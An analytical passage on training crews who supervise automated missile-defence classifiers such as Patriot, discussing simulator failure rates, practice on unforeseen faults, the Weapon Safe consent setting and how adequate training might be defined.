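Kahneman and Klein also warned that professionals can be expert at some parts of their job and not at others, often without knowing where their skill ends. An operator who is excellent at deciding which missile to engage first may therefore be much less skilled, but just as confident, when deciding whether an object is a missile.

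Updates to a learned system disrupt the regular patterns that its operators learn to recognize. If a crew received a new model every 30 days, it would go through 29 versions during 5,000 hours of full-time practice, but its knowledge of how missiles and aircraft move would still apply after each update. This favors spending most of the practice on independent evidence about the target, and teaching each version's known weaknesses in short courses that instructors can replace.

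### What simulators can supply

In a simulator, an instructor can produce a false label whenever one is needed, which seems to solve the problem of rare failures. This is the simulator's greatest advantage over experience in service, but it can distort what crews learn if failures are much more common in training than in war.

Suppose a crew dismisses 90 per cent of false missile labels but also dismisses 10 per cent of correct ones. These rates are invented, and the table assumes that they stay the same outside the simulator:

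| | In training | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Missile labels | 100 | 100 |
| False labels among them | 50 | 4 |
| False labels dismissed | 45 | 3.6 |
| Correct labels dismissed | 5 | 9.6 |

In training, the crew dismisses nine false labels for every correct label it wrongly dismisses, but with the same skill in service it would let through almost ten missiles for every four aircraft it spared. It might do even worse if training had taught it to expect half of all labels to be false.

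Instructors can avoid this by making failures as rare in the simulator as they expect them to be in war. If four in every 100 labels were false, a crew would have to judge 1,250 labels to see 50 false ones. At three minutes per label, that would take about 63 hours. An armed force could fit this into a two-year apprenticeship, and perhaps even into a shorter course.

The more serious limitation is that simulators can reproduce only what their builders know about. For example, Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks that crews were seeing on their screens during the 2003 interference. Hawley and colleagues cite Rasmussen on why training may not prepare operators for extreme situations. Nobody can simulate a fault that is still hidden in the system. Even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the system will behave when it happens. And once an abnormal event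 is part of the course, crews treat it as another routine to learn.

Learned systems weaken this objection in one respect. A simulator can run the actual classifier and feed it thousands of unusual flight paths until it makes mistakes. Crews could practise on these real errors, including some that the system's developers had not imagined. But the flight paths and radar signals would still come from a model. If that model left out interference between radars, crews would not see how interference affects the classifier.

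The value of practising on surprises depends largely on whether it prepares crews for surprises they have not practised. Hawley and colleagues thought it could, if instructors taught each surprise as one example of a wider class. They warned against simply adding the events of 2003 to the course, because the next war would bring other anomalies.

Later events suggest that they were right to worry. By 2017 the Army had added such incidents to its training, yet Hawley reported that crews in operational tests still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when a test went off script and presented something they had not seen or trained for. This is evidence that the skill did not carry over well, though Hawley gives no figures. It is not a fair test of the 2006 proposals, because the crews had practised some surprises within a short course, not under years of expert instruction.

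A fairly simple trial could test directly whether practice on surprises teaches crews something general about diagnosis. Some crews would practise on broken transponders and radar interference, while others spent the same hours on standard battles. All of them would then face a kind of fault that neither group had practised, such as two tracks swapping numbers, mixed in with real missiles. The practice would have worked if the first group recognised the new fault more often and could say what was wrong, without dismissing more real missiles.

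### Whether adequate training can be defined

Hawley had spent years arguing for better training, but in 2017 he wrote that he was "no longer sure" what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise nearly autonomous weapons. He was unsure partly because long practice may teach an operator what to look for but does not make it easy to stay attentive to a quiet screen for 24 hours. He also observed that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if people are in control under the regulations.

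The Army had treated training as a large part of the remedy since its board of inquiry, but had not changed it much. According to Hawley, courses had not become much longer, most changes were additions to old lessons, and operators still moved on before they became truly proficient. DOT&E continued to find crews unprepared for complex engagements.

Even if the training is good, developers have less reason to fix a fault when they can assume that crews will learn to catch it. Some faults are easier to remove than to train for. After 2003 the Army gave Patriot a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track, so an order to ready the launchers could no longer start a launch without that consent. Operators still had to judge whether to consent, though. According to Armed Forces Journal, Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that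 design changes kept creating new training needs.

"Adequate" can be defined. Hawley and colleagues proposed judging crews on whole battles of known difficulty rather than on separate tasks. An armed force could set a minimum share of false labels that crews must catch, a limit on real missiles let through, and a time limit for saying what is wrong. Such a standard would certify a crew only for the kinds of fault in the test, so examiners would have to keep adding unfamiliar ones and retest crews after every significant update.

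Hawley's doubt is therefore strongest for faults that nobody has foreseen, where passing a test cannot guarantee much. For known faults, the Army's experience is not a good reason to give up on training, because the Army never tried the full programme he recommended. To test that programme, the Army would have to keep some crews in post for two or three years under expert instructors, then compare them with ordinary crews on false labels that neither group had seen before.
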